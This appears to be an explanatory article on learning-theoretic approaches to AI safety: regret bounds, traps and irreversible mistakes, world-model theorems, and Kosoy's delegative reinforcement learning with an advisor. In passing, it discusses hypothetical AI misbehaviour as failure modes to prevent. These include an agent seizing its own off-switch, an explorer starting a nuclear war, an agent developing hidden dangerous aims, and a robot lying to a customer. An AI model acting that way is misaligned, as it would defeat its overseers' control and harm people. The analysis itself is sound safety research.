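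In a learnable class, Bayes-optimal policies also have regret that goes to zero in every environment as the horizon grows. Learnability means that some family of policies has this property, so its Bayesian regret, the average under the prior, also goes to zero. Bayes-optimal policies do at least as well on that average, and since the prior gives each environment a fixed positive weight, their regret must go to zero in each one. Dogmatic priors don't contradict this, because a class that combines their punishing environments with ordinary ones is generally not learnable.

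### A good prior or a broad guarantee

Jessica Taylor prefers a good fixed prior to a broad guarantee. For a learnable class, this preference makes little difference over long horizons, because the Bayes-optimal agent also has low regret. She and Kosoy disagree about worlds in which some mistakes are permanent, and Taylor is confident that we live in one.

Taylor points out that people dealt with CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, by thinking about them, and that avoiding nuclear war takes continual thought and could not have been done by trial and error. An algorithm that must eventually do well in every environment in a broad class may have to act on hypotheses that its designers consider unlikely. Her example is an agent that gives a 5% chance to a world in which nuclear war is beneficial, perhaps because it eliminates other destructive technologies for a long time. If the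 agent uses Thompson sampling, it has a 5% chance of starting a war each time it draws a hypothesis.

Kosoy's main reply is that an agent with a fixed prior and no performance guarantee works in our universe only by coincidence, so a theory built on such agents leaves out part of intelligence. People worry about a hostile AI because it would probably succeed in this universe, not just on average over imaginary ones. She adds that some optimism has worked well in the past. The scientists who first experimented with electricity, magnetism and chemical reactions arguably didn't know enough physics to be sure they wouldn't destroy the world, but they had few other ways to make progress.

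That record is poor evidence about permanent disasters, because nobody would be left to record an experiment that had destroyed the world. Taylor also responds to the charge of coincidence, arguing that animals have good priors because evolution produces many and keeps those that work.

Evolution explains why a particular animal has a prior that suits its world, but neither evolution nor Bayesian theory explains why any simple prior should work well in our universe. If physics is simple, an agent with unlimited computing power could start out knowing it, but there is no similar argument for agents with limited computing power. The two researchers then discussed which features of our universe make it manageable, such as the fact that most damage stays local. A precise description of those features would define a class of environments, and one could then try to prove a regret bound for that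 class.

Kosoy also allows that, as a compromise, one could define intelligence by Bayes-optimality and still use regret bounds to guarantee that human knowledge and values reach the AI. Taylor thinks learning theory may help people choose a prior, but she doesn't expect it to produce an algorithm that she would trust with big decisions.

### What an agent with low regret has to know

Many policies can satisfy a regret bound, but they may all have to encode some of the same knowledge. For some kinds of task, researchers have proved that an agent can't have low regret unless its policy contains a model of its environment.

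*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that makes a single decision, such as a diagnosis, in an environment that may have changed in some known way. A causal network describes which variables in the environment directly influence which others, and with what probabilities. The result assumes that the decision does not affect the variables that determine the utility, and that the best decision depends on the state of the environment. The agent has to do well after any of a large set of changes to any of the variables, and after random mixtures of those changes. If its decisions are optimal in all these cases, an observer can use them to reconstruct the causal network for every variable that affects the utility, except for some finely tuned probabilities.

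A simplified example shows how decisions can reveal a probability. A fraction p of the patients on a ward have taken a new drug, which causes a particular side effect with probability q. The other patients don't have the side effect. A doctor guesses whether a randomly chosen patient has it, scoring 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. The patient has it with probability pq, so an optimal doctor switches from guessing "no" to guessing "yes" when pq passes one half. An observer who doesn't know q but sees the doctor switch at p = 0.625 can work out that q is 0.8.

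Now suppose the doctor has a regret of at most 0.02 instead of being optimal. The regret from a wrong guess is the difference between the two options, |2pq − 1|, so the doctor might switch anywhere between pq = 0.49 and pq = 0.51. An observer who sees a switch at p = 0.625 can conclude only that q lies between 0.784 and 0.816. The possible error is proportional to the regret bound. If some other change on the ward raises q from 0.80 to 0.81, the observer may not be able to detect it from the doctor's decisions.

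Richens and Everitt prove the general version of this. When the regret is small, the error in the reconstructed probabilities grows linearly with it, and the reconstructed network may omit weak causal links. Conversely, they prove that a causal model with small errors is enough to find policies with proportionally small regret.

The later theorem of Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, covers agents whose actions change the environment. It assumes an environment with finitely many states, all visible to the agent, in which the probabilities never change and the agent can always get from any state to any other. The agent accepts goals made up of sequences of subgoals, and the depth n of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to that depth, the agent must succeed with at least 1 − δ times the highest achievable probability.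 If P is the true probability of moving from one state to another after a given action, an observer can estimate it from the agent's choices with an error of at most

√(2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ)))

The proof relies on either-or goals. Suppose the delivery robot reaches the lift on 95% of its attempts. Its goal is to commit to reaching the lift either at most k times or more than k times in the next 100 attempts, and then to do so. Its first action fixes the choice. A capable robot chooses "more than k" when k is well below 95 and "at most k" when k is well above it. An observer can estimate the probability by varying k and seeing where the choice changes, without looking inside the robot.

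For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and a depth of 101, the error is at most 0.075. Even the policy of an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate (δ = 0.9) determines the probability to within 0.22 at this depth and 0.022 at a depth of 10,001. Long goals therefore require an accurate model even from an agent that often fails. In contrast, an agent that is optimal for goals about the next state doesn't need a model, and Richens and colleagues prove that its policy gives no useful bounds on the transition probabilities.

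An agent that is allowed some regret need not learn about rare events. If a transition has probability P = 0.001, the permitted error at a depth of 101 with δ = 0.1 is about 0.0047, nearly five times P, so an agent could meet the bound while behaving as if the transition never happens. Ignoring most rare transitions is harmless, but many of the accidents that a safety specification should prevent are rare.

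Both theorems describe agents that already know their environment. With an either-or goal, the first action has to be a good choice, so the agent has no time to learn. An agent that starts without knowing its environment, as Kosoy's do, can't choose well in both of two environments that call for opposite choices. It has to learn its model during the run, and the theorems don't cover its behaviour while it is learning.

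Later work weakened the theorem's assumptions. In their own experiments, Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem gave no useful bound on the error. But the agents' average regret was low, and a simplified version of the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a small average error.

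The 2025 theorem also assumes that the agent doesn't randomise. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes this assumption for δ below one half. The limit makes sense because an agent that knows nothing about the environment can toss a coin between the two options of an either-or goal and still succeed at least half as often as the best agent.

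*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires only a low average regret over a set of either-or goals. This changes the result, because an agent can meet the requirement while being very bad at a few transitions if it is good at the rest. With an average regret of 0.02, the bound on the average error never falls below 0.02, however deep the goals are. When the agent sees only part of the state, an observer can't generally recover the hidden probabilities, because different hidden mechanisms can produce the same observations. Nayebi instead proves that the agent's memory must distinguish histories that require clearly different predictions, provided the goals test the difference.

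Doing well at a single goal requires much less knowledge. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) calculates that an optimal policy for one reward function contains n log m bits of information about the environment, where n is the number of states and m the number of actions. With 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits, while a full transition table has 1,900 independent probabilities. So how much an agent must know to meet a regret bound depends on the range of tasks or environments the bound covers, and a bound for a narrow class may require very little.

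The theorems suggest that people could extract a model from a capable agent they don't otherwise understand, and use it to check whether the agent's plans are safe. However, as Richens and colleagues point out, the theorems prove only that the policy encodes a model. The agent might not use that model for planning.

### Starting from desiderata or from algorithms

All of this assumes that an agent meets the bound, which someone must first prove. Kosoy's agenda starts from desiderata, the properties an agent should have, while other safety researchers start from an algorithm people might build and ask how it could go wrong. Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, thinks Kosoy's approach makes some of the hardest problems look too easy.

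One of Byrnes's examples is an AI that takes control of its own off-switch. Kosoy's approach gives a short argument that this won't happen. Taking control of the switch would lead to a low score, and the agent provably doesn't get low scores. Byrnes can't point to a flaw in this argument, but he suspects it leaves out the hard part.

He explains why with another failure mode. Suppose an advanced agent's goal refers to concepts in its model of the world, and the goal loses its meaning when the agent replaces those concepts with better ones, unless a special mechanism prevents this. If the failure leads to poor performance, nobody can prove a good regret bound for an algorithm without the mechanism, because it doesn't have one. A proof for an algorithm with the mechanism has to show that the mechanism works, so researchers must understand the problem before they can prove the bound.

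Kosoy compares her approach to cryptography. A cryptographer who proves a protocol secure under stated assumptions doesn't list the possible attacks, because the proof covers all of them. Kosoy doesn't consider this too easy, since finding such protocols takes a lot of work and the assumptions remain unproven. She also uses the failure modes Byrnes has in mind to check whether her models leave out anything important.

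Kosoy is right that a finished proof would exclude every failure that lowers utility within the model, including failures nobody had thought of. Byrnes's objection is about how researchers get to the proof. The comparison with cryptography doesn't answer it, because cryptographers also had to understand many attacks before they could design protocols that resist them.

The disagreement matters most if people eventually build algorithms that are hard to prove anything about. Byrnes expects that an AI able to invent new concepts will have to choose which lines of thought to pursue, and that it could develop dangerous aims in the process. He thinks such algorithms may have no provable regret bounds. Kosoy agrees that an agent has to learn how to direct its own thinking, and she is trying to formalise this. She denies having any particular class of algorithms in mind and thinks her framework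 can represent hidden aims as malign hypotheses in the agent's prior.

Byrnes accepts that the two approaches can arrive at the same desideratum, because a researcher who proves something useful about an algorithm can adopt the result as a desideratum afterwards. Neither approach has yet produced a bound for the kind of algorithm he worries about. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy notes that efficient, nearly Bayes-optimal algorithms are known only for priors that are too limited to capture sophisticated models of the real world.

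## Irreversible mistakes and the choice of hypothesis class

A regret bound is a stronger guarantee when it covers a broader hypothesis class, but the class cannot be as broad as AIXI's, which contains every computable environment. No agent has sublinear regret in all of those environments, however much computing power it has, and two very simple environments are enough to prove this.

### Two actions, one of them fatal

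The example comes from Kosoy's 2019 paper. An agent chooses between two actions, a and b, at every step. In one environment, it gets a reward of 1 as long as it keeps taking a. If it ever takes b, it gets 0 from then on, whatever it does. In the other environment, a and b swap roles.

An agent that knew its environment would get a utility of 1 in either case. Suppose a learner takes action a first with probability p. If a is safe, the learner ruins itself at once with probability 1 − p, so its regret is at least 1 − p. If b is safe, its regret is at least p. These two bounds add up to 1, so the learner's regret is at least one half in at least one of the two environments.

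The best the learner can do is toss a fair coin to choose the first action and, if it gets the reward, repeat that action forever. Its normalised regret is exactly 1/2 in both environments, for every discount factor. (In Kosoy's formal definitions the first reward arrives before any action takes effect, which makes the figure γ/2.) The expected total regret grows linearly with the horizon, from 500 over 1,000 steps to 500,000 over a million.

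Suppose some family of policies, one for each discount factor, had normalised regret going to zero in every computable environment. Both of these environments are computable, so the sum of the regrets in them would also go to zero. But that sum is at least 1 for every discount factor, or at least γ under Kosoy's timing, so the class of all computable environments is not learnable.

More actions make the worst case worse. If only one of 100 buttons is safe, there is some button that the agent presses first with probability at most 1/100. In the environment where that button is the safe one, the agent's regret is at least 0.99. The same problem arises with two buttons if only one particular sequence of presses is safe. Over all computable environments, no agent can guarantee a bound on normalised regret below 1, and every agent meets a bound of 1.

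### When a mistake counts as permanent

An action's long-run value is the limit, as γ approaches 1, of the highest utility an agent can still expect after taking it. Kosoy defines a trap as an action whose long-run value is lower than that of some other action available in the same state.

An inescapable state is not always a trap by this definition. For example, if the delivery robot's motor will eventually wear out whatever the robot does, no action loses long-run value by leading to that state.

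For a fixed discount factor, a trap differs from an expensive mistake only in degree. Suppose that an agent that takes the wrong action falls into a pit, gets 0 while it is there, and climbs out at each step with probability 1/D. It spends D steps in the pit on average. With a horizon of H = 1/(1−γ), the coin-tossing policy then has a normalised regret of

½ × D/(D + H − 1)

If D is 1, the mistake makes the agent lose one reward, and the regret is 1/(2H). If D is a million, the regret is 0.495 for a horizon of 10,000 steps, 0.25 for a million steps and 0.0005 for a billion. As D grows without limit, the regret approaches 1/2 at every horizon.

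Other agents are a common source of traps because they have memory. A customer who has caught the robot lying won't trust it as before. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* treats this as a dilemma for learning theory. The environment is irreversible if nobody can erase such memories, but the usual theory fails for other reasons if somebody can.

### Assuming that every mistake is recoverable

Many regret bounds are proved only for environments without traps. The diameter D of an MDP is the longest average time needed to get from any state to any other, using the fastest policy for each pair. An MDP with a finite diameter is called communicating. If the robot's longest journey is from the basement to the roof and takes 30 steps on average, the diameter is 30. If the robot can fall down a lift shaft and never get out, the diameter is infinite.

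*Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) introduced the diameter to describe how hard an MDP is to learn. Its algorithm, UCRL2, records what follows each action in each state and uses this record to determine which MDPs are statistically plausible. It then picks the plausible MDP that allows the highest average reward and follows a nearly optimal policy for it. It recalculates when the number of times it has taken some action in some state doubles. The agent earns a high reward if the optimistic choice was right, and otherwise collects data that correct the mistake.

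For an MDP with S states, A actions and diameter D, UCRL2's total regret after T steps is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

34 × D × S × √(A × T × ln(T/δ))

The comparator here is the best long-run average reward, which doesn't depend on the starting state in a communicating MDP. The regret bound grows roughly as the square root of the number of steps T, so the regret per step goes to zero.

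The constants in UCRL2's bound are large. With 20 states, 10 actions, a diameter of 30 and δ = 0.05, the bound still allows an average loss of 0.36 per step over the first trillion steps. Jaksch and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For any algorithm, some MDP of a given size causes an expected regret of at least 0.015 × √(DSAT), provided that T is at least DSA and the other quantities aren't too small. For the sizes above, no algorithm can guarantee an average loss below 0.01 per step in fewer than 13,500 steps. The two bounds are far apart, so much faster learning than UCRL2's bound guarantees may be possible.

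However, no algorithm can remove the dependence on the diameter. Total regret can't exceed T when rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a bound larger than T is uninformative. For the 20 states and 10 actions above, UCRL2's bound over a trillion steps becomes uninformative once the diameter reaches about 84. The lower bound shows that when T equals DSA, any algorithm loses at least 0.015 per step in some MDP. The time needed to get below that loss therefore grows at least in proportion to the diameter, and no run is long enough if the diameter is infinite.

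Later researchers replaced the diameter with a smaller quantity, the bias span. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (2026) describes it as the largest gap in cumulative reward between any two starting states. It can be finite even if the agent can't return to some states, such as the state in which a parcel is still sealed. Assuming a finite bias span is therefore less restrictive than assuming a finite diameter, but it still rules out real traps. In the example with the fatal action, an agent that starts in the good state earns 1 more per step than an agent that starts in the bad state, so the gap grows without limit.

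Assuming that an environment has no traps is riskier than most simplifying assumptions. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, compare it with assuming that measurement errors follow a normal distribution. An algorithm that relies on that assumption often does only slightly worse on real errors, but one designed as if every mistake were recoverable may fail catastrophically when a mistake is not. UCRL2's optimism is harmless in a communicating MDP, but if an untried action is fatal, that optimism favours trying it.

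### Forgetting earlier mistakes

Another way to get a regret bound is to divide the run into episodes. In one version, the environment returns to its starting state after each episode. This suits board games and simulators, where a failure ends only one attempt. It doesn't suit spacecraft or surgery unless the agent can do all its learning in a simulator that captures every relevant detail.

The other version has no resets and changes the comparator instead. The regret of an episode is the difference between the agent's reward and the reward the best policy would get from the position the agent had reached when the episode began, so it excludes losses caused by earlier mistakes.

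Suppose the coin-tossing agent faces the fatal action in a run of 1,000 episodes, each 100 steps long. With probability 1/2 it ruins itself on the first step and loses all 100,000 rewards, so its ordinary regret is 50,000, or 0.5 per step. Its episodic regret is 50, or 0.0005 per step. All of this comes from the first episode, because from the second episode on, a ruined agent does as well as any policy could from its current state.

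An agent can enter every trap it meets and still have low episodic regret. For example, an environment might contain ten traps, each of which permanently removes a tenth of the original reward, and an agent might enter one in each of its first ten episodes. If episodes last 100 steps and reward is at most 1 per step, each trap adds at most 10 to the episodic regret. Over 10,000 episodes, or a million steps, the total is at most 100, although the agent earns nothing after the tenth episode. Kosoy notes that algorithms with sublinear episodic regret over sufficiently general classes eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they never rule out exploring at random.

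Some researchers apply the same idea at every step, comparing the agent with the best policy along the agent's own path. According to *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs*, this allows sublinear bounds without assumptions about the environment's structure. Jaksch and colleagues show that this measure can require very little of an agent. If the discount factor is zero, a policy that always takes the highest immediate reward has no such regret, even if it never moves to states with better rewards.

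### The cost of trying everything

Asymptotic optimality also evaluates the agent from whatever situation it has reached, so it doesn't penalize the agent for falling into a trap. It is a weaker requirement than sublinear regret, and some agents satisfy it in every computable environment. Cohen and colleagues prove that, under an assumption about the true environment, such agents are destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1.

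Cohen and colleagues' theorem concerns an event E, such as "the agent is destroyed". E stays accessible if a situation that the agent could recognise keeps recurring, and some computable sequence of behaviour, carried out from that situation for a fixed number of steps, would bring about E with a probability that is always above some fixed positive number. If a strongly asymptotically optimal agent is in an environment that satisfies one further assumption, then with probability 1 either E happens or E becomes inaccessible. When E is the agent's destruction, this means that the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", their term for an agent that can no longer reach its own destruction.

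The further assumption is that the environment contains no "heaven", meaning that the agent's expected future reward doesn't come arbitrarily close to the maximum. Individual rewards may still reach the maximum infinitely often.

To illustrate the proof, suppose the delivery robot has driven down a steep ramp nine times and never does so again, though it often passes the ramp. Some computable environment behaves exactly like the true one until the tenth descent, then gives the maximum reward forever. The robot's experience is the same in both, so it avoids the ramp there too. It isn't asymptotically optimal in that environment, because it gives up higher future reward each time it passes the ramp. An agent that is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment must therefore make a tenth descent, then an eleventh, and so on forever. If each descent has at least a 1% chance of wrecking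 the robot, its chance of surviving a thousand of them is at most about 0.004%.

The assumption about heaven matters because a robot that already receives nearly the maximum reward loses almost no reward by ignoring the ramp. Thompson sampling, BayesExp and the agent that makes exploratory expeditions don't need the assumption. Cohen and colleagues report that all three try everything even when they can reach a heaven.

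For weakly asymptotically optimal agents, they prove a similar result in which the recurring situation must occupy a positive fraction of all steps. Neither theorem bounds when the disaster happens, so it could come after any horizon a designer cares about. An event can also become inaccessible for harmless reasons. A chess program that can't destroy itself, for example, isn't incapacitated in any ordinary sense. But E can be any event, including "the robot injures somebody", so the theorems apply to much more than the agent's own survival.

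The theorem does not apply to AIXI because AIXI can stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified Bayesian agent that has two actions. One always gives a reward of 1/2, and the other gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the possibility that this time never comes. With γ = 0.9, trying the uncertain action once at the start has an expected utility of 0.5875, so the agent should explore early. If it tries again at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the action will ever give a reward falls to 1/103. Another attempt then has an expected utility of less than 0.46, so the agent keeps choosing the action that always gives 1/2.

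As a child, one of the three researchers wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never find out. An agent required to perform well in every computable environment has to find out, because the jump succeeds in one of those environments. The designer can avoid this by excluding such environments from the hypothesis class, but must then decide in advance what the agent doesn't need to find out.

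### Favourable worlds and safe starting points

The assumption that there are no traps is too strong, since the real world has some, such as cliffs. A weaker assumption is that traps exist but the agent can learn about them before it reaches them.

Kosoy speculated in 2018 that humanity has avoided traps mainly because its environment is fairly favourable. A single person or small group can rarely lead the whole species into a trap, so human history resembles episodic learning in which each life is an episode. Evolution also experimented for billions of years without producing a gene sequence that destroyed all life. Jessica Taylor replied that most species have gone extinct, and that she would not be satisfied with human extinction just because other intelligent life might evolve later.

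In the same exchange, Kosoy suggested a more exact assumption about a sequence of learners, each more powerful than the last. The weakest learner rarely falls into traps. Once it has explored for long enough, the next learner, given all its observations, rarely falls into traps either, and the same holds for each later learner in the sequence. Under this assumption, anyone who has studied the earlier layers of reality can safely explore the next one.

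This condition may assume very little, because it holds automatically for any learnable class if the weakest learner is the successful learning algorithm itself. Kosoy noticed this and suggested restricting the weakest learner, for example by limiting its computing power. Taylor's objection was more practical. She didn't object to studying such environments, but she didn't expect ours to be one of them, and she would not assume that an algorithm designed only for them was safe to run here.

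*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes another approach, the "expanding safety envelope". The agent starts out knowing at least one safe action for each state it can reach by safe actions. By taking these actions, it may learn that others are safe, and taking those may reveal more.

Suppose the delivery robot knows that it can climb slopes of 4 degrees, and its wheel sensors can detect on any slope whether it could manage one 2 degrees steeper. It can work its way up to 6, 8 and 10 degrees, stopping when the sensors show that the next slope would be too steep. The building also has an old goods lift, but the robot has no safe way to find out whether the lift can carry its weight, so it never uses it.

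The comparator for this approach is the best policy that uses only actions whose safety the agent can discover in this way. That policy doesn't use the lift either, so the robot has no regret for avoiding it, even if the lift would have doubled its deliveries. The designer gets a guarantee in a world with traps because the agent is no longer required to find every good option.

The approach requires the agent to be able to establish with certainty that an action is safe. A rich prior nearly always includes some hypothesis under which a new action is fatal, so the agent can confirm safety only approximately. Kosoy considers letting the agent take occasional risks, but thinks that guaranteeing any kind of optimality would then probably be intractable. She suggests a guarantee that starts only once the agent's beliefs are close to a prior under which it can discover more safe actions by taking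 safe ones.

All these approaches need prior knowledge, and Kosoy argues in her 2019 paper that the problem can't be solved without it. People who can already do the task have this knowledge, but much of it is intuitive and hard to write down. Kosoy's own algorithm gets it by querying an advisor.

### Ignorance or chance

Regret depends on how the designer describes the dangers in the class, as well as on which dangers it contains. The designer could replace the two environments in the two-action example with a single environment that starts with a fair coin flip the agent can't see. On heads, a is safe and b is fatal, and on tails the reverse is true.

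The comparator is still the best policy for the true environment, but the environment now includes the coin, so the policy is chosen knowing that the coin is fair but not how it fell. No policy has an expected utility above 1/2, and an agent that always takes action a gets exactly 1/2, so its regret is zero. With two separate environments, no agent could guarantee a regret below 1/2. The agent ruins itself half the time under both descriptions.

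Kosoy pointed out to Taylor that whether an action is a trap depends on which uncertainty one treats as the agent's ignorance and which as chance in the world. In the environment that includes the coin, both actions have the same long-run value, so neither is a trap by her definition.

The same change of description works for any prior. With the weights w_i and expected utilities V_i^π from the previous section, Bayesian regret measures the agent against

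Σ w_i × max_π V_i^π

which allows a different best policy for each hypothesis. If the designer merges all the hypotheses into one environment that draws a hypothesis at random at the start, the standard becomes

max_π Σ w_i × V_i^π

which allows only one policy for all of them. The agent's own expected utility is the same either way. By definition, the Bayes-optimal policy attains the merged standard, so its regret is zero, whatever the prior. A bound on regret in the merged environment is only a demand for approximate Bayes-optimality, and AIXI with a dogmatic prior meets it while sitting at the charging station.

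The two standards differ by the value of knowing the truth in advance. For the irrevocable button in the previous section, that value was 0.08 per step, so no agent could meet a regret limit of 0.05. If the designer models the button's behaviour as random, an agent can easily meet the limit, but she loses the warning that the task is unsafe to hand over.

Merging hypotheses also weakens the guarantee against accidents. In the earlier example, an injury caps the utility of the robot's run at 0.5. The best policy had a utility of 1, so a regret bound of 0.01 limited the probability of an injury to 2%. If the designer instead treats some dangers as random events within a single hypothesis, the best policy for that environment might have an expected utility of only 0.9. The robot could then meet the same bound with an expected utility of 0.89, and the probability of an injury could be as high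 as 22%.

Some dangers should be treated as chance. If a tyre bursts at random and no amount of study would predict it, every agent would fail when measured against a comparator that foresaw the burst. The difficult cases are facts that somebody could find out, such as whether the goods lift will hold. If the designer treats those as chance, the regret bound gives the agent no reason to find out before acting. Regret alone would not distinguish a safe task from one with an even chance of killing someone, so a safety specification has to state which uncertainties it treats as chance and what utility the comparator attains, or else set a separate limit on the probability of harm.

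### Information that only guessing reveals

Some environments without traps still take too long to learn in practice. The password game from the previous section has no traps, and an agent that knows the password can get from any position to any other in fewer than 40 steps.

With 20 binary digits, an agent that never repeats a guess needs about 524,000 attempts on average. In a run of a million steps, it can try only about 50,000 of the 1,048,576 passwords, so it has less than a 5% chance of finding the right one. An agent that knows the password earns 1 at almost every step, while the learner earns about 0.02 per step on average, so the learner's average regret per step is nearly as high as that of an agent in a trap. In a run of a billion steps, this average falls to about 0.01.

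UCRL2's bound holds here too, but it depends on the number of states. The game takes only a few lines to describe, but it has about a million states because each partial entry is a separate state. The bound therefore guarantees a loss below 0.1 per step only after more than 10²² steps.

Kosoy's proposed remedy deliberately uses the ambiguity between ignorance and chance. No method can infer a random password, so she suggests treating it as chance. The environment is then "a game with a randomly drawn password", and the comparator has to guess too. An agent that knows the rules and searches efficiently therefore has no regret. A learning agent only has to learn the rules, which are the same for every password.

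*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* proposes a rule from algorithmic statistics for deciding which information counts as random. Under this rule, we describe the environment as a program and an input, whose combined length must be close to that of the shortest possible description. Among all such descriptions, we choose the one with the shortest program. The length of that program, called the sophistication, measures how much structure there is to learn, and the rest of the information counts as random. For the password game, the program would contain the rules and the input would contain the 20 digits.

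Kosoy hopes for regret bounds that treat these two quantities separately, so that an environment with simple rules isn't hard to learn merely because it contains random details. She calls them epistemic regret bounds and lists them as a research direction, not a result. One open question is how much longer the program and input may be than the shortest possible description.

That allowance matters for safety because it takes only one bit to specify which of two buttons is fatal, and even a small allowance could let the rule move that bit from the program to the input. The identity of the fatal button would then count as chance, and pressing that button would cause no regret. The rule separates facts by whether they have a pattern, not by whether a wrong guess can be undone, so it could treat a harmless mistake, such as mistyping a password, the same way as pressing the fatal button.

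## Regret bounds for agents that can ask for help

An agent that faces two buttons and doesn't know which one is fatal can't guarantee low regret by itself. If an advisor knows, the agent can let the advisor press first and then keep pressing the same button. It has no regret whichever button is fatal, and it needs help only once. Kosoy calls this setting delegative reinforcement learning. Her 2019 paper proves a regret bound for larger problems, in which the advisor must be reliable about danger but may otherwise be a poor guide.

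### How delegation works

In each round, the agent either takes an ordinary action or delegates. If it delegates, the advisor picks an action, which affects the environment as if the agent had taken it. The agent then sees the advisor's action and the resulting state. It knows the reward for each state from the start, so it only has to learn how the environment responds to actions.

Kosoy requires an "ε-sane" advisor, who never takes an action that is a trap and, in every state, takes a long-run optimal action with probability greater than some ε > 0. With ε = 0.1, the advisor can act suboptimally in nearly nine steps out of ten, as long as it does no permanent damage.

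Each of the agent's hypotheses specifies the environment's transition probabilities and the probability that the advisor takes each action in each state. Since the advisor never enters traps, the agent treats an action as safe in a state under a hypothesis if the advisor has any chance of taking it there. This lets the agent learn about dangers without experiencing them.

The algorithm is a version of Thompson sampling that starts with N equally likely hypotheses and draws a new one to follow every T steps. The agent takes an action only if it is safe under every hypothesis the agent still considers possible, and otherwise delegates.

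After each step, the agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and permanently discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η. If it discards the hypothesis it was following, it spends the rest of the interval taking actions that are safe under every remaining hypothesis, and delegates when no such action exists.

In the earlier sections, the delivery robot had no safe way to find out whether the old goods lift could carry it, but now it can ask the caretaker. The robot assigns equal probability to two hypotheses. In the first, the lift is sound, and the caretaker uses it 30% of the time and the ramp otherwise. In the second, the lift would collapse, so the caretaker always uses the ramp.

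When the robot draws the first hypothesis, it would take the lift, but the lift isn't safe under the second hypothesis, so the robot delegates. If the caretaker takes the lift, the robot rules out a collapse and can use the lift from then on. If the caretaker takes the ramp, the probability that the lift is sound falls to 0.7/1.7, or about 41%. With η = 0.01, the robot gives up on the lift after the caretaker chooses the ramp 13 times in a row. If the lift is sound, this has a 0.97% chance of happening, and the robot then never uses the lift.

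Without the threshold, the agent might never stop asking. Evidence often makes a hypothesis very improbable without ruling it out, and the agent delegates if the advisor avoids an action under even one remaining hypothesis. Discarding improbable hypotheses lets the agent take small risks.

An ordinary Thompson sampling agent would have taken the lift as soon as it drew the favourable hypothesis. Delegation also helps with Jessica Taylor's example of an agent that might start a nuclear war. When a delegating agent draws the hypothesis that war is beneficial, it only asks for help, provided that its other hypotheses include one under which the advisor would never start a war.

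### The regret bound

Kosoy's main theorem concerns the agent's normalised regret, averaged over the N hypotheses. It is at most a constant C times

ηN + t̄/T + √((1−γ) T ln N / η) + ((1−γ) T ln N / η²) × (1/ε + A)

Here A is the number of actions, and t̄ measures how much reward an agent can lose through a recoverable mistake, averaged over the hypotheses. If t̄ is 9, the agent loses at most about nine steps' worth of the maximum reward.

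The term ηN comes from the risk of discarding the true hypothesis. The term t̄/T accounts for the possibility that the agent ends an interval in a worse position than the best policy would have reached, which happens less often when intervals are longer. The square-root term bounds the reward the agent loses by following wrong hypotheses. The last term accounts for the reward lost by delegating, since a mediocre advisor earns less than the best policy.

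The proof depends on the agent's remaining uncertainty, which starts at ln N nats. The agent delegates only when it can't tell whether the advisor might take some action, so it learns something by watching. As long as the true hypothesis has not been ruled out, each delegation gives the agent information of at least order ηε on average, so the expected number of delegations is at most of order ln N/(ηε). Following a wrong hypothesis also gives the agent information, unless the rewards would be the same under every remaining hypothesis, in which case the agent loses nothing by following it.

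A smaller η makes the agent less likely to discard the truth but more likely to ask for help. Kosoy lets η shrink like (1−γ)^(1/4) and T grow like (1−γ)^(−1/4), which makes all four terms shrink at the same rate. The agent's regret in every one of the N environments is then below

C × (N⁶ × ln N × (1/ε + A) × (t̄ + 1))^(1/4) × (1−γ)^(1/4)

With high probability, the number of delegations is of order (1−γ)^(−1/4), so it grows about tenfold when the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer.

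The theorem doesn't give a value for C, but if C = 1, with 10 hypotheses, 10 actions, ε = 0.1 and t̄ = 9, the bound on regret is about 146 × (1−γ)^(1/4). Regret can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative for horizons below about 460 million steps. Guaranteeing a regret of 0.01 requires a horizon of about 4.6 × 10¹⁶ steps, or nearly 1.5 billion years at one action per second. At that horizon, the chance of more than about 8 × 10⁸ delegations is at most 0.02. That many delegations would average one every 56 million steps, and at one second each would take the advisor 26 years.

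These figures rise steeply with the number of hypotheses. If the other quantities stay the same, going from 10 hypotheses to 20 makes the required horizon 83 times as long, and going from 10 to 100 makes it two million times as long.

The bound may be much looser than necessary. In the two-button problem, the algorithm delegates once and has no regret. But with that problem's values (two hypotheses, two actions, ε = 0.5, t̄ = 0 and C = 1), the formula guarantees a regret of at most 0.01 only when the horizon is at least about 18 billion steps.

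An agent that delegated at every step would also avoid traps, but it wouldn't meet the bound. For example, suppose one of ten slot machines always pays 1 and the others pay nothing. An advisor who picks machines at random never enters a trap and plays the best machine 10% of the time, so this advisor is ε-sane for any ε below 0.1. An agent that always delegates earns 0.1 per step on average, so its normalised regret is 0.9 at every horizon. Kosoy's agent uses the advisor to find out which machines are safe, then works out for itself which one pays.

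### Traps, smaller accidents and endless questions

Kosoy's proof also limits the chance that the agent ever enters a trap, which is a more direct safety claim than the regret bound. The agent can't enter a trap unless it has discarded the true hypothesis, because until then it takes only actions that the advisor might take under that hypothesis. Averaged over the hypotheses, the chance of ever discarding the true one is at most η(N − 1). With 10 hypotheses and η = 0.0001, this average is at most 0.09%, so the chance in any single environment is at most 0.9%. The limit applies to the whole run, including late traps that would add little to regret because of discounting.

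It doesn't apply to damage that the agent can make up for later, such as a collision with a trolley that somebody can repair. Such accidents affect only the regret.

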